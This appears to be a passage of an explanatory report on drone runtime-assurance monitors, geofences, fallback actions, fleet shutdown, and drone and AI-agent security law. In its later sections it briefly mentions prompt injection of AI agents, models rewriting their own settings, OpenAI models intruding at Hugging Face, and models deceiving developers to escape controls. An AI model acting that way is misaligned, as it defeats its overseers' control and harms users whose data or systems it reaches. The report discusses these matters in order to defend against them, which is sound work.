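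The same device is also useful when nobody is attacking the drone. *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, gives the example of a drone that flew away from Fort Huachuca, an army base in Arizona.

### A simple monitor for a complex autopilot

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and its usual form is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. On a drone, they could repeat these steps many times a second:

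1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as continuing east at 20 metres a second.
2. The monitor calculates whether the backup controller could still stop the drone before the boundary if it took over a moment later.
3. If so, the drone carries out the action.
4. If not, the monitor hands control to the backup, which brakes and then hovers or lands.

The drone stays inside the boundary as long as the monitor and backup work, even if the complex controller contains errors, malware or a language model that obeys misleading signs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design partly because developers cannot yet fully verify realistic AI-based controllers.

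Autopilots already have geofences and pause commands, but these depend on the autopilot's own complicated software. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for logic errors in PX4 and ArduPilot, ran tests in simulation, and confirmed 105 errors by hand. In one case, PX4 reported that it had paused while the drone kept flying to its next waypoint. In another, PX4 accepted a no-fly zone that an operator added during a mission but didn't recheck the route, so the drone flew into the zone. Only eight of the 105 errors were failures to enforce a safeguard, and simulation doesn't show how often they occur in real flights, but a separate monitor could catch errors of this kind.

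### How much room a drone needs

The monitor can let the complex controller continue only while

d > v·t + v²/(2a) + e

where d is the measured distance to the boundary, v is the speed towards it, t is the reaction time, a is the braking deceleration and e is the largest likely error in the measured position. A multicopter brakes by tilting backwards. If it tilts by an angle φ and holds its height, a = g·tan φ, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator* uses this formula, which it takes from a guide by Germany's aviation authority.

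With a tilt of 30 degrees, a reaction time of one second and a position error of 3 metres, the distances are:

| Speed | Reaction | Braking | Position error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 2 m | 3 m | 10 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 9 m | 3 m | 22 m |
| 20 m/s | 20 m | 35 m | 3 m | 58 m |

Braking requires working motors and a controller that carries out the monitor's commands. If the attacker controls the autopilot and there is no separate backup, the monitor may only be able to cut the power. The drone then keeps moving forward as it falls, and from speed v and height h it travels about v·√(2h/g), ignoring wind and air resistance. At 20 metres a second and a height of 100 metres, that is about 90 metres. The monitor has to act at least that far from the boundary, and the ground in between has to be empty.

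EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists two ways to set the width of this empty strip: making it equal to the drone's height above the ground, or calculating how far the drone would travel sideways as it fell. The calculation is uncertain enough that NASA (2020) ended two drones' flights in mid-air to collect data on how they fell.

### NASA's test

*SAFEGUARD* (Young, Dill and colleagues) describes a monitor of this kind that NASA built and flew on several drones. It has three boundaries. The outermost is the hard limit the drone must never cross. A termination boundary sits inside it, set back by the greatest distance the drone could travel after the monitor ends the flight. A warning boundary further in gives the autopilot a chance to turn back first. The two inner boundaries move as the drone's speed changes.

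In one test, a drone flew along a street at 8 metres a second towards a no-fly zone over a road junction. Safeguard warned the autopilot, which backed away and tried again, backing away three times in all. The team then made the autopilot ignore all commands, including the warning. The drone flew on to the termination boundary, where Safeguard made it land before it reached the zone.

The test simulated a broken autopilot, not an attacker trying to defeat the monitor. Safeguard also ended the flight with a landing, to spare the aircraft, so the test didn't show where the drone would have fallen without power. Young and colleagues expected a rugged version to weigh about 230 grams. A large delivery drone could carry that easily, but it is nearly as much as the smallest consumer drones weigh.

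### What the monitor must not share

A monitor gives little protection if the attack that defeats the autopilot defeats the monitor as well.

| Part shared with the autopilot | What an attacker could do | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and operating system | Switch off the monitor with the same malware | A separate processor |
| Satellite receiver | Mislead both with one false signal | A different kind of positioning |
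| Command receiver and ground station | Order the monitor to stand down | A separate receiver, or no radio |
| Map of boundaries | Move or delete a no-fly zone | A map that someone else signs |
| Update server and signing key | Replace both programs with one file | A separate key, and updates only by cable |

Ordinary geofences usually fail on the first two rows. Young and colleagues note that commercial drones typically run the geofence on the autopilot's processor and rely on satellite positioning. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026) points out that PX4's failsafes are also part of the flight-control firmware. An attacker who replaces the firmware therefore replaces the failsafes too.

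The map of where a drone may fly is an easily overlooked weakness. Shrestha and colleagues warn that attackers who alter an operator's database could turn off no-fly zones. In NASA's prototype, the operator loaded the boundaries before the flight, so an attacker who controlled the operator's computer could have given even a sound monitor the wrong limits to enforce.

EASA's *Means of Compliance with Special Condition SC Light UAS Medium Risk 01* (2022) covers systems that end a flight when a drone leaves its permitted area. It calls for a separate command receiver, ground unit, radio band and position source. The system may share the drone's power supply, because a drone that loses power crashes inside the area anyway. The position source may use the same technology as the autopilot's, so a second GPS receiver is enough.

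That is reasonable for accidents, since two receivers seldom fail at the same time. For a common type of lower-risk operation, EASA assumes that a drone leaves its area less than once in 1,000 flight hours and that the termination system fails less than one time in 100. If these failures are independent, a drone escapes less than once in 100,000 hours, but they are not independent when a spoofer misleads both receivers. If spoofing sent a drone out of its area once in 10,000 hours and defeated the termination system every time, the total would be up to 11 escapes in 100,000 hours. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about duplicate components in general and recommends combining different sensors or algorithms.

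### When the position is false

Spoofing can take a drone past a monitor's boundary just as it can past an ordinary geofence, so the error e in the formula has to cover the largest shift an attacker could introduce undetected. In the earlier example, a camera that matched the ground against a map limited that shift to roughly 10 metres. At 20 metres a second, the drone would then need a margin of 65 metres instead of 58. With only satellite positioning, e has no reliable upper limit, so no margin is certain to be enough.

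Proofs that treat an imperfect monitor's errors as random don't remove this problem. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of mobile phone networks, discusses a published bound on the risk of failure that depends on a monitor's measured rates of missed and false alarms. An attacker can cause errors that never occurred when those rates were measured. The study examines when a monitor with falsified measurements can still determine whether it should switch, and the same question applies to drones.

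NASA gave Safeguard a second source of position, a network of small radio transmitters on the ground. This works on a test range, but a city would have to install and protect the transmitters. When the two sources give different positions, the monitor may not be able to determine which is false. The cautious response is to land, so anyone who can disturb either source can bring the drone down, though this is still better than letting the attacker choose where it goes.

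### Limits that depend on the situation

A boundary on a map applies regardless of what the drone is doing, but an order to land that is normal at the end of a delivery is suspicious during take-off. Tufekci and Tunc built this context into their detector for spoofing and other attacks, mentioned earlier. They divided a flight into seven states (idle, armed, take-off, mission, landing, disarmed and error) and listed the legitimate changes between them. For example, a drone can go from take-off to its mission or to the error state, but not straight to disarmed.

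The detector uses a neural network rather than enforcing this list as a set of permissions. The network receives the current and previous state along with the latest 20 messages, and estimates whether they are normal or belong to one of four types of attack. If it detects an attack, the detector is designed to drop the command and instruct the autopilot to return or land.

Tufekci and Tunc recorded about 500,000 messages from one home-built drone, in ten runs of normal flight and ten of each attack. The detector's 98% accuracy is less impressive given that a version with very little training already scored 80.77%, and that version's other published score is exactly what a detector would get by always giving the most common answer. Both accuracy figures match whole numbers out of 52 (42 and 51), which suggests a test set far smaller than the recordings would allow. If the detector was right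 in 51 of 52 cases, its true accuracy could be as low as about 90%.

Detection took 225–275 milliseconds, mostly spent waiting for messages. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers about 5 metres in that time, which is easy to include in the safety margin. The computing cost depended on the hardware:

| Companion computer | Power without detector | Power with detector, no attack | Power while flooded with false commands | Processor cores used |
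|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 2.75 W | 5.07 W | 6.02 W | 3.5 of 4 |
| Jetson Nano | 3.22 W | 4.24 W | 4.53 W | 1 of 4 |

The extra 2 or 3 watts would matter little on a drone whose motors draw 200. The processor load is a bigger problem, because a Raspberry Pi would have almost no capacity left to process camera images.

The detector also runs on the companion computer, so an attacker who takes over that computer can switch off the detector. A plain table of permitted commands might be small enough to verify and run on a separate monitor. Tufekci and Tunc mention such a table as a comparison but give no results for it, so it is unclear how much the neural network adds.

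Physical limits can depend on the situation too. A fixed safety margin has to suit the worst conditions, which makes it needlessly strict the rest of the time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, had mobile robots recalculate their safe limits while running and choose among several backup controllers. The robots stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults. An attacker could try to falsify the context, for example by making strong wind look like calm air, so the monitor should loosen its limits only on evidence it can check independently.

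### Choosing a fallback

Once the monitor steps in, the drone has to do something, and no action is safe everywhere.

| Action | How an attacker could exploit it | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Keep the drone there until its battery runs low | It must eventually come down nearby |
| Return | Change the stored home position or falsify the current one | It may fly over more people |
| Land | Trigger the landing in order to steal the drone or parcel | It may come down on a road or in a crowd |
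| Open a parachute | Trigger it at the wrong moment | The wind decides where it lands |
| Cut the power | Trigger it above a crowd | From 30 metres, it can hit the ground at 24 m/s |

An attacker needs little skill to force a drone into a fallback mode. Sharifi and colleagues cite demonstrations in which modest radio interference did this to commercial drones. According to *Glitch in the Sky*, a drone running PX4 by default first holds its position so that a pilot can step in, then carries out a final action. The pause helps when the signal loss is brief, but a jammer can keep blocking the signal until the pause ends.

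Even simple backups, such as returning home or leaving a no-fly zone, need thorough testing. Returning home is only as safe as the stored home position, which an intruder on the command link can change, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025). Liang and colleagues found that PX4 didn't consistently check a new home position against no-fly zones, so an operator could set an unsafe one by accident. They also found that in a narrow corridor between two no-fly zones, backing out of one could carry a PX4 drone into the other, and it could go back and forth until someone took over.

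Parachutes have a similar weakness. According to ArduPilot's documentation, the drone must be above a minimum height and not climbing when the parachute opens. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) reports that Kim and colleagues were able to open a parachute during a climb because the software did not enforce such conditions in flight. A separate monitor could check the conditions before passing on the command to open the parachute.

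NASA describes a sensible order for Safeguard: stop and find another route, then make an emergency landing, and cut the power only if all else fails. Cutting the power has to be rare. Zipline and Uber's goal of a million deliveries a day would mean about 333,000 flight hours a day if each flight lasted 20 minutes. A monitor that wrongly cut the power once every 10,000 flight hours would crash about 33 healthy drones a day.

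### Shutting down a whole fleet

An operator that finds malware in some of its drones may want a single command that stops all of them, which might contain the attack. Staff can't deal with thousands of aircraft one at a time, and an attack that spreads through a shared server could reach the rest within minutes.

The objection to a shutdown system is that an attacker who gains control of it could bring down the drones without exploiting any other flaw. At a million deliveries a day, an average of 14,000 drones would be in the air, and one order to cut the power would drop them all. If one in 1,000 hit somebody, 14 people would be hurt or killed. An attacker might not even need access, since a convincing false alarm could persuade the operator to give the order. The draft European standard for flight termination requires the system to be independent of the rest of the drone but excludes IT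 security, according to iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*.

A command that only forbids new take-offs provides most of the benefit of a fleet-wide shutdown without most of the danger, because it can't make a drone fall. If flights last 20 minutes, the whole fleet will be on the ground within 20 minutes. An attacker could still use the command to stop deliveries, including urgent medical ones, but that would do much less harm than thousands of crashes. If some drones can't safely finish their flights, the operator could order them to land, and each drone's monitor would select the nearest site from a stored list. Only the monitor on each drone should be able to cut that drone's power, and only when the drone reaches its own termination boundary.

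A command to land can't reach a drone whose link the attacker is jamming. Operators can instead give drones permission to fly for, say, ten minutes at a time and stop the fleet by not renewing that permission. Jamming then can't keep a drone in the air, because a drone that receives no renewal lands when its permission expires. But an ordinary server failure would also force every drone in the air to land, and an attacker could cause such a failure on purpose. Granting permission for a full flight and renewing it only on the ground avoids this problem, but makes the fleet slower to shut down.

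### Keeping one lost drone from exposing the rest

A large operator can give each drone its own signing key and split its fleet into groups with separate ground stations, passwords and staff accounts. This limits how many drones it would need to shut down after a compromise.

In the earlier example, an operator whose 500 drones shared a vulnerable ground station had a 39% chance of losing the whole fleet in a year, for an average loss of 197 drones. If the fleet is split into ten separate groups of 50, the chance of losing at least one group is still 39%, but the average loss falls to 24 drones. Losing all 500 becomes extremely unlikely unless the attacker compromises something the groups still share, such as the update server. Staged rollouts help reduce the risk from a shared update server.

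People can also carry malware between groups. In 2011 a virus that recorded pilots' keystrokes infected the systems behind American Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base. Shrestha and colleagues report that it spread on removable drives, which bypassed the separation between classified and public networks, and that it survived repeated attempts to remove it. A technician who updates every group from the same memory stick would give malware the same way to spread.

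Some rules apply to a whole fleet, and a monitor on one drone can't check them. Fifty drones might each stay within their own limits while all heading for the same small park. For drones that fly in formation, as in light shows, EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) recommends examining common-mode failures, in which a single cause makes several drones fail. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) proposes a monitor for groups of reconnaissance drones, which has so far been tested only in simulation. When messages from some drones go missing, the monitor reports the group's status as unknown instead of assuming that the drones are following the rules. This prevents an attacker from hiding a violation by jamming the drones' reports, but the operator then has to decide whether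 to ground drones that may be working normally.

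## Laws, standards and the reporting of flaws

Many of the defences described so far are optional. A manufacturer can sell a drone with message signing turned off, and the owner of an AI agent can run it without a sandbox. Governments can require such measures, but most American rules on the security of drones and agents are still proposals or voluntary guidance. The European Union has set requirements for connected products, though most don't apply until December 2027.

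### Why makers may spend too little on security

A security feature is worth having for society as a whole if

Δp × L > c

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of a harmful attack, L is the total harm from one attack and c is the cost of the feature. The maker and buyer compare the cost only with their own share of the harm, s:

Δp × s × L > c

Suppose a feature costs $10 per drone and cuts the chance of a harmful hijacking over the drone's life from 10 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. If a hijacking does $500,000 of harm on average, the feature prevents $45 of harm per drone. But if bystanders bear 90% of the harm, the maker and buyer save only $4.50 between them, so they have no financial reason to pay for it.

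Buyers also can't see how secure a product is. They can compare two drones' cameras and flight times, but not whether the drones check the signatures on their updates, so a maker that spends more on security may lose sales to a cheaper rival. Markets do provide some security, because large customers can demand tests and a company can lose business after a public failure. This works less well for hobbyist drones and free AI agents.

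Another remedy is to make the maker pay for harm to strangers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and poor cybersecurity as a possible defect. The maker stays liable even if a hacker helped cause the harm. The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and the destruction of private data, but not the theft of a company's customer list. Victims also need evidence, which is hard to get when a hijacking looks like an ordinary crash. A small maker could go bankrupt before paying for a large disaster.

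The table shows which of the main rules are binding.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Part 108 (US) | Operators, makers and service providers for drones flown beyond the operator's sight | Proposed |
| Remote ID (US) | Pilots and makers of most drones | In force |
| Covered List (US) | Companies seeking approval for new foreign-made drones | In force, with wider sales bans proposed |
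| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers, importers and sellers of connected products | Reporting duties in force, most others from December 2027 |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the most powerful AI models | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of such models | From 1 January 2027 |
| NIST and OWASP guidance on agents | Nobody | Voluntary |

### Flights beyond the operator's sight

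Most commercial drones in the United States have to stay within their operator's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes how this restriction limited the response to Hurricane Helene, when drones could have surveyed long stretches of flooded highway and carried supplies to isolated communities. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule known as Part 108, officially *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, that would make flights beyond the operator's sight routine.

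Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final Part 108 rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under White House review on 3 December, and its requirements could change before it comes out.

Part 108 would also impose the first cybersecurity duties on these flights. *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that operators would have to write a policy for keeping intruders out, limiting employees' access and responding to attacks, and review it every year. Companies that provide flight planning and tracking would have similar duties. Manufacturers would have to protect their drones against unauthorised electronic interference, including malware and attacks through software suppliers.

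The manufacturers' duty would probably rule out a drone that accepts commands from anyone on its radio link, as PX4 does by default (CVE-2026-1579). It should also lead manufacturers to sign their updates. But the proposal excludes jamming, and it is unclear whether false satellite signals count as unauthorised interference. The proposal would also not cover a drone that its owner flies only within sight under the existing rules.

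The FAA does not require a specific technical standard, but it expects to accept standards similar to the Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This lets manufacturers adopt better methods without waiting for a new rule, but Crowell & Moring warns that it also leaves companies unsure what counts as compliance. A company could have a good written policy and still configure its drones badly.

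Operators would have to report a loss of control or an intrusion within 96 hours of when it happens, not when they discover it. Intruders often go unnoticed for longer than that, so an operator that found one after ten days would already have missed the deadline. Counting from discovery would be more practical, though it would give a careless operator less reason to look for intrusions.

One part of the proposal could create a new weakness. In some areas, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones, so drones would depend more on position broadcasts to avoid other aircraft. The usual broadcast system, ADS-B, does not verify the sender. Ryan reports that the FAA reopened this part for public comment in January, and that GAO later found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions.

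### Remote identification

Remote ID works roughly like a number plate that a drone broadcasts by radio. It gives the drone's identity, position, speed and altitude, and usually the position of its control station. The FAA has enforced its Remote ID requirement since March 2024, with exceptions such as recreational drones under 250 grams.

Remote ID broadcasts would not have prevented any of the attacks described in earlier sections. They can help police find a careless owner, but a spoofed drone broadcasts the same false position that its autopilot uses. Sharifi and colleagues call Remote ID "highly unsecured". Anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate a drone that isn't there, and an attacker can use a real broadcast to find the operator.

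Digital signatures could make false identities harder to broadcast, but they would require managing keys for more than a million drones. A signature would identify a drone but would not keep it out of a restricted area. According to Rout and Kumar, that would take hardware and software that drones now lack.

### American restrictions on foreign-made drones

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve almost any product containing a radio before it can be sold in the United States. In December 2025 it added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment it considers a national security risk (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, 2025). New models on the list can't get approval, but shops can still sell models approved earlier, and owners can still fly them.

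The restriction has three main exemptions. The first covers drones on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list, which have passed security tests that include attempts to break into them. The second covers drones made in the United States with at least 65% American components by value. In July the FCC (2026) extended both until January 2028. The third covers individually approved products. *Covered List Roundup*, by the law firm Wiley, says this approval requires a commitment to move production to the United States. *FCC No Longer Fears Chinese Toys, Lifts Ban On Super-Cheap Drones* (Werner, 2026) reported in June that the FCC had also lifted the restriction for very cheap toy drones.

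Two further proposals would affect models that are already approved. On 17 July the FCC proposed ending imports and sales of approved equipment from nine companies. sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) notes that owners could keep flying the drones they already own. The Chinese manufacturer DJI called the plan a "total reversal", according to TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC*.

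Four days later the FCC proposed to ban most sales of foreign-made drones it considers "military-grade". It listed seven categories, including drones that can swarm, those that carry a thermal camera and those that weigh at least 55 pounds. Comments closed on 2 September, and DroneXL's *FCC Drone Deadline Is Tomorrow. Fewer Than 3,000 Comments Are In* (2026) reported that few of the country's nearly half a million certified pilots had responded. The ban was still a proposal on 1 December, when Timm's *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* (2026) objected that thermal cameras are among the most useful tools for search and rescue.

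The original listing could also have made existing drones less safe, because FCC rules forbid changes to listed equipment, including firmware updates that fix security holes. The agency waived the ban in January, and FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extends the waiver until at least January 2029. If the waiver lapsed without a permanent replacement, owners could be left with known vulnerabilities that the maker was not allowed to fix.

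### Country of origin or technical requirements

The best argument for restricting drones by origin is that a security test can't show what a manufacturer will do later. A drone may pass every test and then receive a harmful update with a valid signature, because the maker holds the signing key. A government could order a company under its control to send such an update. The national security determination behind the FCC's decision warns that foreign-made drones could be "disabled at will via software updates". Domestic production would also matter in a war, when foreign suppliers might stop deliveries.

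However, most of the attacks in earlier sections came from outsiders, not manufacturers. An American drone with an unprotected PX4 link accepts false commands as readily as a foreign one. The FCC's rule also covers products from allied countries. Neither the 65% threshold nor the list of "military-grade" features, such as thermal cameras, measures how easily someone could hijack a drone.

The Pentagon's reasons for the exemptions show that security is only part of the purpose. FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026) includes a Pentagon finding that drones on the Blue UAS list pose no unacceptable risk at present. In the same finding, the Pentagon originally limited their exemption to a year so that officials could reassess whether imports threatened the American drone industry.

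Outsiders can't fully judge the case against particular companies, because some of the evidence is secret. DJI is also challenging its place on a separate Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's military. Godoy and Freifeld (2026) report in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* that in August an appeals court found no publicly stated reason for one of the grounds for listing DJI and told the lower court to reconsider. The lower court had looked only at the unclassified evidence.

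Technical requirements for all makers would do more against the attacks seen so far than restrictions on origin, but they can't remove the danger that a hostile government could control a maker. Restrictions on origin address that danger. A government could require signed commands and updates on every drone and, for sensitive uses, also exclude makers that a hostile government could control. The Blue UAS programme already combines security tests with a ban on drones from certain countries. Excluding every foreign maker adds little protection against hijacking and leaves buyers with fewer secure products.

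### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a network or another device, wherever it was made. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect their products' security. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix is available. These duties also cover products already on the market.

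The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. They can help authorities connect attacks on different companies. But while the law was being negotiated, security specialists objected that a collection of reports on unrepaired flaws would be a valuable target for spies. The law allows the national team to delay sharing especially sensitive details.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may sell only products that have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must normally provide security updates for at least five years and, where technically feasible, release them separately from feature changes. A pilot could then fix a security hole without having to learn a new way to take control of the drone. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

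A drone sold with an open command link would probably violate the rule on default settings. So would a server that lets one customer's login reach thousands of robot vacuums, because the law treats servers as part of a product if the product needs them to work. The law also requires products to install security updates automatically by default, where that suits the product. This spreads fixes quickly, but a malicious update would spread just as fast.

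The act excludes products certified under EU aviation law and those made or modified exclusively for defence or national security. Ordinary consumer drones carry a CE mark instead of an aviation certificate, so they appear to be covered. The military drones that Germany grounded in November would probably be exempt. Volunteers who publish open-source software without selling it are also exempt, and foundations that support such software have lighter duties. A company that builds PX4 into a drone and sells it bears full responsibility, which is close to the division of work PX4's developers already favour.

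### Rules and guidance for AI agents

The Cyber Resilience Act can cover an agent that a company sells as installable software, but generally not one that people use only through a website. In the United States, the most specific guidance on agent security is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents against threats such as prompt injection, and in February it announced an initiative to develop standards for agents. Another NIST project concerns how to identify agents and control what they may access.

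NIST can't fine a company for ignoring this work, but voluntary guidance can gain legal force when a customer writes it into a contract or a regulator accepts it as proof of compliance. The FAA proposes to accept standards like NIST's Cybersecurity Framework in this way.

OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list includes hijacked goals, misused tools, excessive privileges, compromised add-ons, poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents. It covers nearly every attack on agents described in earlier sections, so a developer who works through it will at least consider false memories and malicious skills. But it sets no maximum attack success rate, and nobody has to pass a test before selling an agent.

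California's SB 53 is binding, but it is about catastrophes. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

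A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has similar definitions but shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by The Paypers, reports that the state has opened registration for these companies.

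Neither law would have required Microsoft to report EchoLeak, because a leak of office documents is not a catastrophe. The intrusion by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the models had also deceived OpenAI. Both laws also apply to developers of the most powerful models, while many agent flaws are in software, add-ons and settings that other companies supply. Data-breach laws may require a company to notify people whose personal data an agent leaked, but not to explain the flaw to other users of the same agent.

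### How researchers disclose flaws

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor, the vendor confirms and repairs it, and the two publish the details on an agreed date. They usually include a CVE number so that customers, security companies and government agencies know they are discussing the same flaw.

Many researchers set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish a flaw even if the vendor hasn't fixed it. Without a deadline, a vendor could leave customers exposed indefinitely. But publishing early can give attackers instructions before owners can protect themselves. Drones also take longer to repair than websites because each owner may have to install the update. A researcher can reduce this danger by first announcing the flaw and a temporary protection without the technical details.

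### Why prompt injection fits the CVE system badly

A typical CVE entry lists a product, the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw. This works when a programmer left out a check and can add it. When a model follows instructions in an email, there may be no faulty line of code, because the behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted together during training.

Flaws are also hard to count. The CVE Program generally assigns separate CVE numbers to flaws that a vendor can fix independently. Ten differently worded emails that all hijack an agent could count as ten flaws or one, and new training might stop six of them, though no one could predict which six.

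There is also no clear point at which a flaw in a model counts as fixed. Suppose training reduces an attack's success rate from 5% to 0.5%. A researcher who then tried the attack 20 times would have a 90% chance of seeing every attempt fail, and might report that the vendor had fixed the flaw. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

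Many agents also run on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can change the model or its filters without telling anyone. If the vendor doesn't publish a notice about a flaw, customers who never hear of it have no reason to check old logs for stolen data, and nobody outside the company can count how often such flaws occur. The usual argument for not publishing is that customers have nothing to install. Since 2024 Microsoft has published CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything, but other vendors don't have to do the same. EchoLeak has a CVE number because of Microsoft's policy.

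CVE numbers suit flaws in the software around a model, such as the missing check for real clicks in Claude for Chrome or the settings file that Kiro let its model rewrite. A programmer can repair these, and anyone can test the repair. For the model itself, attack success rates for each version would be more useful to customers than CVE numbers, if published with the number of attempts and whether the attackers adapted to its defences, but no law described here requires vendors to publish them.

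### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Most civilian security laws exempt weapons, although a hijacked weapon could do far more harm than a hijacked delivery drone. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text. The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

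The countries in these talks have not settled whether the text will cover security against hijacking. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles. Under one of them, states developing such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and false data, as well as the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons. The principles are not binding and set no technical standard. A stronger rule could require states to test weapons against hijacking and to include a way to end an attack without relying on the compromised software. Other countries would find compliance hard to verify, because foreign inspectors allowed to examine a weapon's software might also learn how to attack it.
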